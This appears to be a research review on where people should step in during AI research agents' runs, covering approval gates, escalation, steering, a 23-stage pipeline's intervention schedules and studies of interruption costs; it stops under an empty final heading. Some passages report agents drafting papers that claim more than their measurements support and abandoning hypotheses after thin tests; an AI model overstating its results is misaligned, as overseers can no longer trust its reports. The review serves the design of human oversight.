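# When and where people should step in on the work of AI research agents: interface design, interruption and the cost in speed

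## What is an intervention point in the work of an AI research agent?

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that carries out several steps of a research project without step-by-step instructions. Depending on its tools, it can search the literature, write and run code, submit jobs to a computing cluster or operate a laboratory instrument. A run is one continuous piece of this work, from the brief in which a person sets out the question to a result or a stop. Runs last from a few hours to several weeks, which is too long for a person to watch throughout. An intervention point is a moment when a person can change what the agent does next, or when the system asks them to.

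People could step in at many moments in an agent's work. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, describe a multi-week computational study of copper-zinc catalysts by an agent system that their company, Prentis AI, developed. The system made 13,679 tool calls (single actions such as starting a calculation or reading a file), and people intervened 16 times, about once in 855 calls. Approving every call would defeat the purpose of using an agent. But if people leave all checks to the end, Fei and colleagues explain, an unnoticed early failure invalidates the later calculations and forces an expensive restart. To choose moments between these extremes, people need to know what happens during a run.

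### One project from brief to write-up

*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) documents a project small enough to follow from end to end. A person asked for a four-page paper that would contribute a machine-learning method to climate science, within the limits of a 12-core consumer computer, 7 GB of memory and 90 minutes. The agent, which ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, then reviewed the literature, formed a hypothesis, planned and ran experiments, analyzed the results and wrote the paper. A manager agent assigned the tasks to sub-agents.

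The hypothesis concerned gaps in maps of sea-surface temperature. Kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, can estimate a missing value from the known values around it, but the computing time of a direct solution grows with the cube of the number of points, N. On a regular grid whose opposite edges join up, fast Fourier transforms give the same answer in time proportional to N log N. AI reviewers rejected the hypothesis twice, and the agent went back to the literature and added 15 sources before they accepted it.

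For the experiment, the agent took 2,005 monthly maps beginning in 1856, kept the years 2016 to 2022 for testing, and hid some cells of the test maps to see how well the method filled them in. It also planned a forecasting test and decided beforehand that the forecasts had to beat three simple alternatives, one of which assumes that present conditions will persist. Sub-agents that reviewed the code found two bugs, one of which had made the confidence intervals meaningless, and the agent fixed both. The calculations took 78.7 seconds. In the analysis, the gap-filling errors were about 14% of the data's standard deviation. The forecasts failed their test at all four time horizons, and the paper reports this. AI reviewers listed 12 defects in the draft, including contradictory statements about the forecasts, and accepted the second version.

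This was the second of two iterations, which together took 13 hours and 52 minutes. The first produced a complete benchmark but used synthetic data, because the agent had avoided installing extra software. A person then sent the agent back to the hypothesis stage to look for a result with more empirical weight, and allowed it to install a library for reading real observations. Chen and colleagues count four human steering events: the brief, this redirection, a reminder that references did not count towards the page limit, and comments on the draft. This slightly understates the human involvement, since a person also ordered a separate check of the finished paper's figures and used another model to audit its citations.

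### Who starts the pause

A pause for human input can start in three ways. A gate is an intervention point that the designer fixes in advance, where the run waits for a person. An escalation is a pause that the agent starts to ask a person something. Steering is a correction that a person makes on their own initiative during the run.

*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system that has all three. An agent controls a mass spectrometer that wears away the surface of a sample with an ion beam and analyses the particles that come off. Each measurement destroys the spot it measures, so a mistake permanently uses up material. Before anything runs, the researcher reviews the plan at two gates. At the first, they decide whether these are the right measurements for the scientific problem. At the second, they read the executable version, safety limits first, and decide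 whether it is safe to run. The agent then works alone. After each measurement it can accept the data, correct a setting and measure again at a spare location, retry once with the same settings, or "escalate and hold", which pauses the instrument until a person responds. The researcher can also step in at any time with instructions in ordinary language that stay within the safety limits. In the reported study, 35 measurements took 8.1 hours and needed less than two hours of the researcher's attention.

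The names developers give these pauses do not reliably show which type they are. Ievlev and colleagues call the pauses after measurements "checkpoints", and Chen and colleagues use the term "review gates", but software normally makes the decision in both systems, so neither is a gate in the sense used here. Nine of the 16 interventions in the catalyst study are grouped together as approvals and escalations, so the total does not show how often the agent asked and how often the design required it to wait.

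Who starts a pause matters because each kind of pause can fail for a different reason. Designers can place gates only at moments they foresee. Escalation can deal with surprises if the agent recognises them as such. Steering depends on a person happening to be looking.

### Permission to act and judgment about the research

People also step in for two purposes. One is to authorise an action, which is separate from judging whether the action makes scientific sense. A permission prompt requests this authorisation for a single action, such as running a command or changing a file. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when an agent must stop before an action, instructs the model under test to involve a person only when the action is materially risky, for instance because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse outside the agent's own workspace, and not merely because the agent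 is about to commit to something.

The other purpose is to judge whether the research question is worth asking, whether the experiment can answer it, and what the result means. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that takes the scientist's input only between research rounds, so nobody has to supervise individual tool calls. The scientist sees candidate hypotheses based on the evidence so far, selects one, and can add guidance for the next round.

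A single pause often serves both purposes. In the laboratory system of *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves the objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget of a campaign once. The agent may then measure a failed sample again, but it cannot exceed the budget or choose a sample from outside the approved set. Approving the objective is a scientific judgment, while approving the budget is mostly a permission. The redirection in the sea-temperature project also served both purposes, because the person asked for a more significant result and authorised the software needed to get it. PACE-SIMS has a separate gate for each purpose, so a reviewer who is satisfied that a plan is safe is less likely to believe that they have also checked its science.

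Judgment about the research can be broad or narrow. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks to design an image-recognition network. Their complete record lists nine human interventions, which they call strategic. People set the brief, gave the agent access to the literature, raised the scale of the problem and eventually ended the programme, while the agent chose each hypothesis, wrote the code and interpreted the results. But before the last phase, people added five example directions to the brief, and the agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that adding these examples was an intervention that shaped the direction of the work.

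The idea that people can keep one part of a task and hand over another is older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with one for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An agent might therefore search the literature and compare hypotheses alone, leave the choice among them to a scientist, and then run the chosen experiment without further approval. More recent scales tend to return to a single ranking. *Levels of Autonomy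 for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents on five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer. A single scale is convenient for describing a whole product, but the four-function model is more useful for placing intervention points because it allows the level of automation to differ from one function to the next.

### Four channels for human feedback

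Existing systems differ a good deal in where they let people intervene. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) reviewed agents for scientific discovery and sorted 19 representative systems by the main channel through which they receive human feedback.

In seven of the 19 systems, a person supplies a research question and gives feedback on the finished paper or report. These include AI Scientist v2, which automates the path from idea to manuscript, and Kosmos, another autonomous discovery system. An expert may well spot a fatal flaw at this stage, but by then the agent has used all its time and computing on the flawed version.

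Four systems let people step in between phases of the work. Agent Laboratory, whose agents have separate roles in a research workflow, pauses after a phase for high-level comments. Denario goes further by keeping each phase's inputs and outputs in editable text files, so a scientist can correct an intermediate result before the next phase uses it.

In another four systems, people give feedback mainly on the research plan. Organa, a robotic chemistry assistant, accepts criticism of the plan before execution, and MAPPS, a system for materials discovery, requests approval step by step. People give this feedback before the work it concerns, so it can shape the experiment.

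The remaining four let users steer during the run. In FreePhDLabor, a user can interrupt at any time and write a correction into the memory that the agents consult. ScienceClaw lets scientists redirect agents by commenting on a shared platform. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025), which is not among the 19, shows the plan as a live document, and the user can pause the run, edit the plan or the code, and resume. Steering during the run gives the most control, but it needs either a person who monitors the run or an agent that asks at the right times. The agent that Emami and colleagues tested rarely asked unless instructed to do so at every step.

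Emami and colleagues conclude that most systems leave people to set goals and verify work. The finished-artifact systems are the largest group but not a majority, so this conclusion depends partly on the phase-level systems, which also put people in a supervisory role by stopping for review. The feedback people give supports the same conclusion, since they mainly assess output quality in 11 of the 19 systems and mainly correct the work directly in only three. These proportions are only a rough guide to the field, because the systems were selected for a position paper that argues for closer collaboration, and many support more than one channel.

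### What makes an intervention point natural

A channel determines how a person can reach a run, but not when they should. Emami and colleagues, discussing who is accountable when such systems cause harm, suggest future study of how to design interfaces with "natural intervention opportunities", but do not define the phrase. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) identifies much the same gap for programming agents, which lack a principled way to find meaningful control points and show them to users.

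There is no established definition of a natural intervention point, so this report uses a working one: a moment when a decision is pending, the evidence needed to judge it is available, and stopping loses little work. The definition applies to judgments about the research. It doesn't cover permission prompts, because an agent must ask permission to delete data just before the deletion, even if pausing then is inconvenient.

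The first condition excludes moments when a person could only undo what the agent has already done. In the sea-temperature project, the person objected to synthetic data after a full iteration, which took nearly eight hours. They could presumably have seen the same problem in the first experiment plan, while the choice was still open. It is impossible to know whether they would have objected then, and some of the early work may have carried over into the second iteration.

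The catalyst study illustrates the need for evidence. Formate, a molecule that sticks to the copper surface, affects which metal collects there, and the study's draft paper claimed that the surface's geometry reversed this effect. The claim compared two calculations, but a separate auditing agent noticed that they also differed in how densely formate covered the surface (0.19 against 0.08). New calculations at matched densities overturned the claim. A reviewer would have had nothing to assess before the two original results existed. A useful pause after that point had to show the densities along with the headline energies, because a reviewer who saw only the energies would probably have approved the error.

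How much work is lost by stopping depends on the experiment. Ievlev and colleagues could pause after every measurement because the sample could be left until work resumed. They point out that in a study of diffusion under changing temperature, the intervals between measurements are part of the experiment, so a pause would alter the result. In such a study, the natural intervention point is after the whole series of measurements.

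The definition still includes more moments than anyone could use. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent submitted one experiment at a time and regained control only when the job had finished. At that point the result was in, the next hypothesis was still open and nothing was running, so all three conditions held after each of roughly one hundred experiments. People intervened nine times. Whether they chose the right nine moments depends on how much human judgment improves the decision and how much the interruption burdens the person who has to decide.

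## Which stages of research gain most from human judgment?

Human judgment seems to help most when an agent chooses what to test and how, and when it interprets the results. It adds least to writing and running code, which agents now do largely on their own. The evidence comes from one experiment that varied the stages at which an agent received guidance, and from a few projects whose records show where people stepped in or where an agent working alone went wrong.

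### One pipeline, seven schedules

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes an agent system that turns a research idea into a paper in 23 stages. Broadly, stages 1 to 8 review the literature and form a few hypotheses, stages 9 to 15 design, run and analyse an experiment, and stages 16 to 23 produce the paper. As built-in safeguards, agents in contrasting roles debate the hypotheses and later the results, and a program compares the numbers in the draft with the logged measurements. The system also does not draft a paper if an experiment leaves no usable measurements.

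To find out where guidance helps, Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten small machine-learning topics under seven schedules of intervention. Four of the schedules included interventions at some or all of six stages that the researchers consider decisive: literature screening (stage 5), the choice of hypotheses (8), experiment design (9), analysis of the results (14), the paper draft (17) and a final quality check (20). Schedules that covered the same stage gave the system the same input there. Each finished paper received a score from 1 to 10 and needed at least 5 for acceptance.

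| Schedule | Stages with input | Valid papers (of 10) | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted, as a share of valid papers | Accepted, of all 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | none | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Three gates | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Six chosen points | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | 8 stages | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | all 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
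| Early points only | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late points only | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which makes schedules with many failed runs look better. Late input and the three gates both have a 50% acceptance rate, but late input led to three acceptable papers and the gates led to five. The last column counts all ten topics. The six-point schedule still comes first, with seven acceptable papers against two for no input, but it leads the three gates by only two papers. Its lead in quality also shrinks if every failed run gets the lowest possible score, 1, which gives means of 6.0 for six points, 5.2 for every stage and 5.0 for three gates.

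### What early and late input repaired

Early input mainly made the experiments feasible. For a topic on ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models, the agent had planned an experiment with 240 combinations of conditions. Human guidance cut this to 60 and specified which statistical tests to use. Experiments in this system get only five to ten minutes by default, so an oversized design may run out of time after a fraction of the conditions. But early input alone raised mean quality by just 0.25 points over no input. As Liu and colleagues explain, a well-scoped experiment can still end in a paper that claims more than the measurements support.

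Late input addressed those claims by leading the agent to match its conclusions to the measurements and state how far they applied. It could do little for an experiment that had already failed, and four of the ten runs produced no valid paper. Across all seven schedules, 11 of the 13 failed runs stopped at the paper draft, but the problems began earlier. Sometimes a software package was missing or a dataset would not load, and sometimes the design was too ambitious for the time available.

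A study of cross-validation shows both kinds of repair. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the data and testing the model on it. With no human input, the agent compared eight versions and measured exactly zero bias and zero variance for all of them. Different methods should not give identical results, so the experiment was almost certainly unable to tell them apart. An automatic check flagged the identical conditions, but the run continued. The check on the paper's numbers found no problem, because the zeros were real measurements. The agent produced a complete paper that gave no basis for choosing a method.

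Under the six-point schedule, the agent received guidance to make sure that the methods produced different results and that the slowest one fitted the time limit, and to make no claims about quantities missing from the logs. It compared nine procedures, found differences between them and stated the study's limits. The first paper scored 4.0 and the second 8.0. Someone who read only the first draft could have noticed the zeros, but replacing them would by then have required a new experiment.

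However, covering both halves of the process is not enough by itself. The three gates also include early and late input, and their papers averaged 5.03. The six-point schedule, which scored 2.24 points higher, adds input on the choice of hypotheses, the analysis of results and the draft, so input at these three stages would have to account for the difference. The phase-boundary schedule had eight pauses, yet its papers scored slightly below those from the three gates. A phase boundary is a convenient place to stop, but the decision that shaped the phase may have been made several stages earlier.

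### Why did approving every stage score lower?

This account does not easily explain the result of the every-stage schedule. That schedule includes all six chosen stages, with the same input, yet its papers scored about two points lower on average, so something at the other 17 stages would have to do harm. Liu and colleagues argue that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". Approval fatigue cannot explain the difference, because the inputs followed a script and did not come from live reviewers. An approval might still do harm if its text went into later prompts and distracted the model. The experiment did not test this by running the system with approvals at those 17 stages and no other input.

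The other possible explanation is chance, since agents rarely take the same path twice and each schedule had only one run per topic. Liu and colleagues also ran the system three times per topic without human input and kept the best paper, which raised the mean score from 4.03 to 5.62. If repeated scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three lies on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this gain implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points for one topic. A difference between two schedules, each with six to ten papers, then has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. The estimate is crude, partly because the repeated runs also succeeded on topics where a single run would have failed.

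By this measure, the gain from early input alone (0.25 points) is far too small to distinguish from luck. So are the differences among the three-gate, phase-boundary, every-stage and late-input schedules, whose means all lie between 4.86 and 5.19. The six-point schedule's lead of 3.24 points over no input is too large to dismiss. Its lead of 2.08 points over the every-stage schedule is a little more than two standard errors. That would be fairly convincing in a single planned comparison, but it is less convincing when the six-point schedule is singled out as the best of seven.

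The number of valid papers also varies by chance. The runs with no input and the runs with late input were treated the same until the experiments ended, yet eight of the first group and six of the second produced a paper. Late input probably did not cause the extra failures, since nearly all failed runs lacked usable results.

It is also unclear how much less intervention the six-point schedule required. Liu and colleagues report 6 interventions for six points and 23 for every stage in their results table, but 19 and 29 in the text. The six-point schedule also lets the system pause when it is uncertain, which may explain part of the difference. The six-point schedule needed about a quarter as many interventions as the exhaustive one by the table's counts, but about two-thirds as many by the text's. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that guidance on a few scientific decisions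 beats no guidance than it does that extra approvals make papers worse.

### Who graded the papers

The system's own quality check at stage 20 produced the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 in the cross-validation study. Liu and colleagues name no other grader for the full papers, so the remaining scores probably came from that check too. This is a problem because the three-gate, six-point, every-stage and late schedules all put expert input at stage 20, where it could affect the grade as well as the paper. The guidance also called for claims that matched the logs, and the better cross-validation paper passed the quality check because its claims did. That paper clearly improved on a page of zeros, but an independent reader might not have scored it four points higher.

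The expert input was also scripted rather than live. It always arrived on time and never included a mistaken approval, so the results may overstate what busy researchers would achieve. Advice to check for identical results is also easier to write after seeing that failure. But a live expert might notice problems that a script does not cover.

A second evaluation avoids some of these problems. It covered 25 topics, including the ten above, and assessed the code, the logs and a short write-up instead of a full paper. Two AI graders from outside the pipeline scored this material, and human experts scored a subset as a check. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.648 with the six-point guidance and 0.596 without it. This 9% gain is much smaller than the 80% gain in the full-paper scores, but the scales measure different things, and some of the benefit may lie in the paper writing that this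 evaluation left out. Guidance raised the score for analysing results most, by 0.081, compared with 0.030 for code and 0.016 for running it.

### Choosing the question

In economics, *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system with two human decisions, one at the start of the process and one at the end. The system writes empirical papers from existing datasets, such as a long-running survey of health and nutrition in China. A researcher first picks a question from a list of candidates. Agents then analyse the data, write the paper and revise it, and the researcher decides whether it is good enough to publish. Twelve of 14 runs produced a finished manuscript with no other human input.

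Before proposing any questions, the agents record which variables the dataset contains and where values are missing. With this record, 69 of 79 proposed questions (87%) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) without it. Questions proposed without the record were most often infeasible because they required a variable that the dataset did not have. Since most questions are already feasible by the time the researcher sees the list at the gate, the researcher can concentrate on which of them is worth answering.

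This choice seems to matter because revision can apparently improve a paper's argument without making its question more interesting. As the agents revised their drafts, an AI reviewer's overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10, with clarity up 2.1 points but novelty up only 0.3. A person who wants an interesting paper therefore has to start with an interesting question. The scores are weak evidence, though, because the reviewer was the same language model that had written the papers, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge.

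They also did not run the system without its gates, so the runs do not show how much the researcher's choices improved the papers. In their main example, the agents proposed eight questions, seven of them feasible. The researcher apparently chose the one the system had ranked first, on whether education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women in China. If so, the gate changed nothing in that run.

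The gate still has some value as a record, because the list of rejected candidates shows how many questions were available. A system that can test dozens of questions at about a dollar each makes it easy to publish only the ones with significant results, and Zhu and Wang stress that the list does not solve this problem.

Neither gate covers the identification strategy, the argument for reading a pattern in the data as cause and effect. Zhu and Wang say that this often takes expert judgment, but their agents choose the strategy without human help. In the study of rural women, the first draft scored only 3.2 for identification, and the AI reviewer warned that the causation might run the other way. The agents added analyses and the score rose to 5.8. A gate at the analysis plan would have let an economist raise the objection before the agents wrote a paper around the first strategy.

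### Testing an idea before dropping it

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people leave all the scientific decisions to the agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

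The agents failed at testing their ideas rather than at coming up with them. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested the most ambitious hypotheses first, on small, synthetic or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the results were weak. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

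One agent was supposed to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model substantially less accurate. The agent tried several signals from inside the model. None of them worked, and it wrote a paper arguing that such signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap"; a few failed attempts could not rule out every other signal.

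Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, so they required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could begin writing, but they let a subagent waive the rule if it considered the exploration sufficient. The other agent, which studied whether people can measure and adjust the personality traits of a language model, still planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods and settled on the first after five. If moving on had required a person's approval, that person would have had to decide then whether one small test justified ignoring the other two methods. The evidence was available, and stopping would have delayed the work only slightly.

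The agents needed someone to decide which criticisms were fatal more than they needed another list of faults. A reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the original authors later found, including the hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, said that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

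People intervened three times, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask the agents to make the papers more readable, but never on the science. One agent spent the extra time on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. After the agents rewrote the papers, the reviewers still gave them 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. As with the late input in the 23-stage system, help with the draft did not make up for weak experiments.

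The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent found real data to test on, but it too ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution. The researchers also plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. No version of the study gave the agents scientific guidance, so it shows which decisions went wrong but not whether a person would have corrected them.

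### Recognising an exhausted direction

A researcher whose approach keeps failing can abandon it and start again. Neither agent in Kirgis and colleagues' two "shadow projects" did this, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Safdar and Saadeldin's image-recognition project gives some idea of what happens when people step in after an approach keeps failing.

Working alone, the agent made its biggest advance with its first change, which raised accuracy on a small image dataset by 21 percentage points, about four-fifths of the total improvement on that dataset. After 13 experiments, progress almost stopped. The agent kept adjusting settings, but only six of its next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points. People then gave it access to the literature, let it change the code more freely and told it to base each hypothesis on a source or label it an extrapolation.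 The share of hypotheses that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%.

The success rate rose only from 36% to 38%. The intervention changed the kind of experiment the agent tried, without making any single experiment much more likely to succeed. Safdar and Saadeldin note that they made several changes at once, so they cannot attribute the effect to access to the literature. With only one run, it is also impossible to know whether the agent would eventually have left the plateau by itself.

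People also had to step in when the project moved to a harder dataset. The agent kept settings that had worked on the first one, and some of them now did harm. Blending pairs of training images, for example, had reduced accuracy on the first dataset but improved it on the second. The agent re-tuned these settings only after people told it to. A change of dataset or scale is easy to foresee, so a designer could put a gate there to check which earlier findings still hold.

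Later pushes were less successful. Before the last phase, people demanded bolder hypotheses and gave examples, but only two of the next 18 hypotheses improved the network, by at most 0.26 points. The dataset was much harder by then, so the low success rate may be weak evidence about the advice. After its best result, the agent proposed five narrow variations in a row, and all of them failed. In its notes from this period, it repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different approach, but it usually proposed another variation next.

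In both studies, the agents' own files contained the warning, either as critical reviews or as notes about a lack of progress. A person would only have needed to read it and change the brief. A long series of failed experiments is therefore a promising place for human judgment, even if each experiment looks reasonable on its own.

### Keeping the work running

Engineering needed far less human help. In the work of Kirgis and colleagues, the agents repaired rented computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was the software fault that people fixed. This surprised the team's collaborators. Before the runs, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

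Practical help can still determine whether a run produces anything. Some runs of the 23-stage system failed because packages and datasets were missing, which a person with the right access could often have supplied in minutes. In the economics project, two of the 14 runs stopped because a statistical model did not converge on sparse data, and a researcher had to adjust the sample. The adjustment was partly a scientific decision, since changing the sample can change what a result means.

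Such problems can also take up much human time that is missing from the record of interventions. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, two of which corrected the agent's working habits. People told it to stop checking the job queue and, later, to reread its research log at the start of each session. The list does not include the one to two hours a day that the researchers spent watching for failures while the project was active.

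## When is an interruption worth its cost?

An interruption is worthwhile if the errors it is likely to prevent would waste more time than the interruption takes. This is usually true of decisions that commit an agent to many hours of work and rarely true of routine actions. The time an interruption takes includes not only reading and answering but also the time the person needs to return to what they were doing before.

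### Returning to an interrupted task

Resumption lag is the time a person needs to resume a task after an interruption. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) attribute one explanation of it to the psychologists Altmann and Trafton: an interruption suspends the person's goal, and the mind has to reactivate it before the work can continue.

Bailey and Konstan measured how much interruptions slowed people down on very short tasks. Fifty people each did 18 computer tasks of about half a minute, such as adding four numbers or counting how often a word appeared in a table. For half of the participants, a news summary or a question about shares sometimes covered the screen midway through a task. These people took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, a difference of one to eight seconds, not counting the interruption itself. The slowdown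 tended to be greater on harder tasks, probably because people had more to hold in mind.

After an interruption, someone who is writing a grant proposal or debugging an analysis has more to reconstruct than someone halfway through a sum. Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers and found that the programmers began coding within a minute in only 10% of sessions. They started editing without first visiting other parts of the code in only 7%. Some of these sessions may have followed a long break rather than a brief question, so the figures show how much people rebuild when they return, but not how much rebuilding a single interruption adds.

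Field studies of office work give much longer estimates of recovery time than laboratory studies do. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites several that put it at 10 to 25 minutes. These figures may include time people spent on other things before returning to the original task. That time still matters to an agent's designer if the agent's question led people to do those other things, but the designer can't assume that every permission prompt adds 25 minutes.

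Preparing for an interruption may shorten the time it takes to get back to work afterward. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume suspended work. A question that waits in a corner of the screen leaves time to write such a note, unlike a window that takes over the screen.

### Waiting for a task boundary

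A task boundary is the moment between two parts of a person's own work. The usual argument for interrupting there is that the person has finished with one set of details and has not yet taken in the next. Bailey and Konstan tested this by giving the other half of their participants the same news summaries and share questions between tasks instead of during them. This group showed no slowdown on the main tasks. It made errors on roughly one in ten tasks, compared with two in ten for the group interrupted during tasks. Its anxiety rose by 6 points during the session, compared with 12 for the interrupted group, on a scale from 20 to 80.

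The result for speed is weaker than it first appears, because Bailey and Konstan found a slowdown only when they compared each person's interrupted tasks with the same person's uninterrupted ones. When they compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference in time. They attributed this to large differences in speed between individuals, which is plausible with 25 people in each group.

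People in the interrupted group made extra errors, as many on the tasks that nobody interrupted as on the others. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were holding some attention in reserve for the next interruption. If so, an agent that might ask a question at any moment takes up some of a person's attention even while it is silent, and the person may work better if they know that no question will arrive before, say, eleven o'clock.

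An earlier experiment, *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), looked for good and bad moments to interrupt a task. Twenty-five people watched recordings of computer work and marked where one step ended and the next began. The points most viewers agreed on became the predicted good moments. Sixteen people then corrected documents, summarised news clips and searched for publications. A full-screen news item interrupted them at a good moment (for example, just after a correction), at a bad one (in the middle of a correction), at a random one, or not at all.

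Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones. But timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took or on resumption lag. Adamczyk and Bailey could time the lag only to the nearest second, so they may have missed a small difference. Iqbal and Bailey later cited this experiment among those in which interrupting at boundaries reduced resumption lag, although it showed no such effect.

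Another reason for caution is that a system that knows nothing about the person's work interrupts at random moments, not the worst ones, so the practical gain from good timing is the difference between good and random moments. Annoyance and frustration were lower at good moments than at random ones, but not significantly. Good timing was clearly better than random timing only for time pressure. In the news-clip task, the pop-up window also hid the video people were trying to watch, which would have been irritating however little they were concentrating.

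Iqbal and Bailey tested the idea on longer, more realistic work. In an experiment first reported in 2008, 16 people spent about two hours either writing a program or drawing a diagram, and each received 16 notifications. Their software, Oasis, delivered some of these immediately and held others until it detected the next boundary. Waiting reduced frustration by 20% and the time people took to acknowledge a notification by 25%, but the average delay was about 90 seconds. They also measured how long people took to resume the main task, but do not list an improvement in it among their main findings.

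A ninety-second delay matters little in a run that lasts hours, so there is little reason to interrupt immediately unless the agent is about to do damage. Detecting the boundary is harder. In an earlier test, users agreed with Oasis on only 43% of the boundaries in programming and 40% in diagram editing. A researcher's calendar or an "ask me now" button might work as well as software that monitors their typing.

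The participants also wanted notifications about their current task at a small boundary, such as the end of a few lines of code, while they still had the details in mind. Other messages could wait until they left the task altogether. By that standard, a question about an experiment should reach a researcher quickly if they are working on the same project, and otherwise wait for a larger break.

### Faster work, more stress

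People can hide the cost of interruptions by working harder. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people to play a human-resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged about every two minutes with a simple question about either human resources or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

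People finished a set of emails in 22.8 minutes without interruptions and in 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. They made no more errors when interrupted, and they were faster partly because they wrote slightly shorter emails. Their reported stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they also reported more frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues think that people speed up to make up for time they expect to lose. Participants worked this way for about 20 minutes at a time, so the experiment could not show whether anyone could keep it up for a day.

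This makes it harder to measure the cost of an agent's questions in minutes alone. A team that tracks only its output might see no harm from frequent interruptions until people grow tired of them. The results also suggest that a question's relevance reduces disruption less than people think. Questions on the same subject as the emails were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs, even though workers in an earlier field study had described related interruptions as helpful.

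In all these experiments the interruption was a nuisance, and researchers studied its effect on the main task. When an agent asks for a review, the interruption is itself important work, and a hurried answer may let an error through. Bailey and Konstan's participants finished the interrupting questions about 15% faster when they came during a task than between tasks. The difference was only marginally significant, and the questions had no right or wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the faster answers were worse. If they were, bad timing would lower the catch rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer stops, as well as make the pause more disruptive.

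### Unrequested help for programmers

Studies of proactive programming assistants, which offer help before anyone asks for it, come closer to the situation of a researcher working with an agent. *Need Help?* (Chen, Mozannar and Zhu, 2024) presents a chat assistant that makes unprompted suggestions and helps the programmer add them to the code. The user study found that adding the assistant had significant benefits, but that details of its design affected how much people used it and how well it worked.

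*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports on five days of use of a similar assistant, ProAIDE, outside the laboratory, in programmers' own editing software. ProAIDE could offer help when a programmer wrote an ambiguous prompt, declined an edit that the AI had proposed, or committed changes, which means recording a finished set of edits in the project's history. The programmer could engage with the offer, dismiss it or ignore it.

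The study recorded 229 such offers. People's responses to each type stayed stable over the five days, with no visible trend towards dismissing every offer. But the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to 8, and the people who remained may have been those who minded interruptions least. Eight of the 18 participants chose to keep using the assistant afterwards. Some found that it gave them more to think about, and one was unsure "when to use inline AI and chat".

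The three triggers fall at different points in the programmer's work. A commit normally ends a piece of work, while someone who has just declined an edit is probably still in the middle of the problem. An assistant that shares a screen with the programmer can easily make use of these differences. But a programmer can ignore an unwanted offer of help with almost no effort or delay, whereas an agent's run that has stopped at a gate for a decision stays stopped until someone responds.

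### Two sets of boundaries

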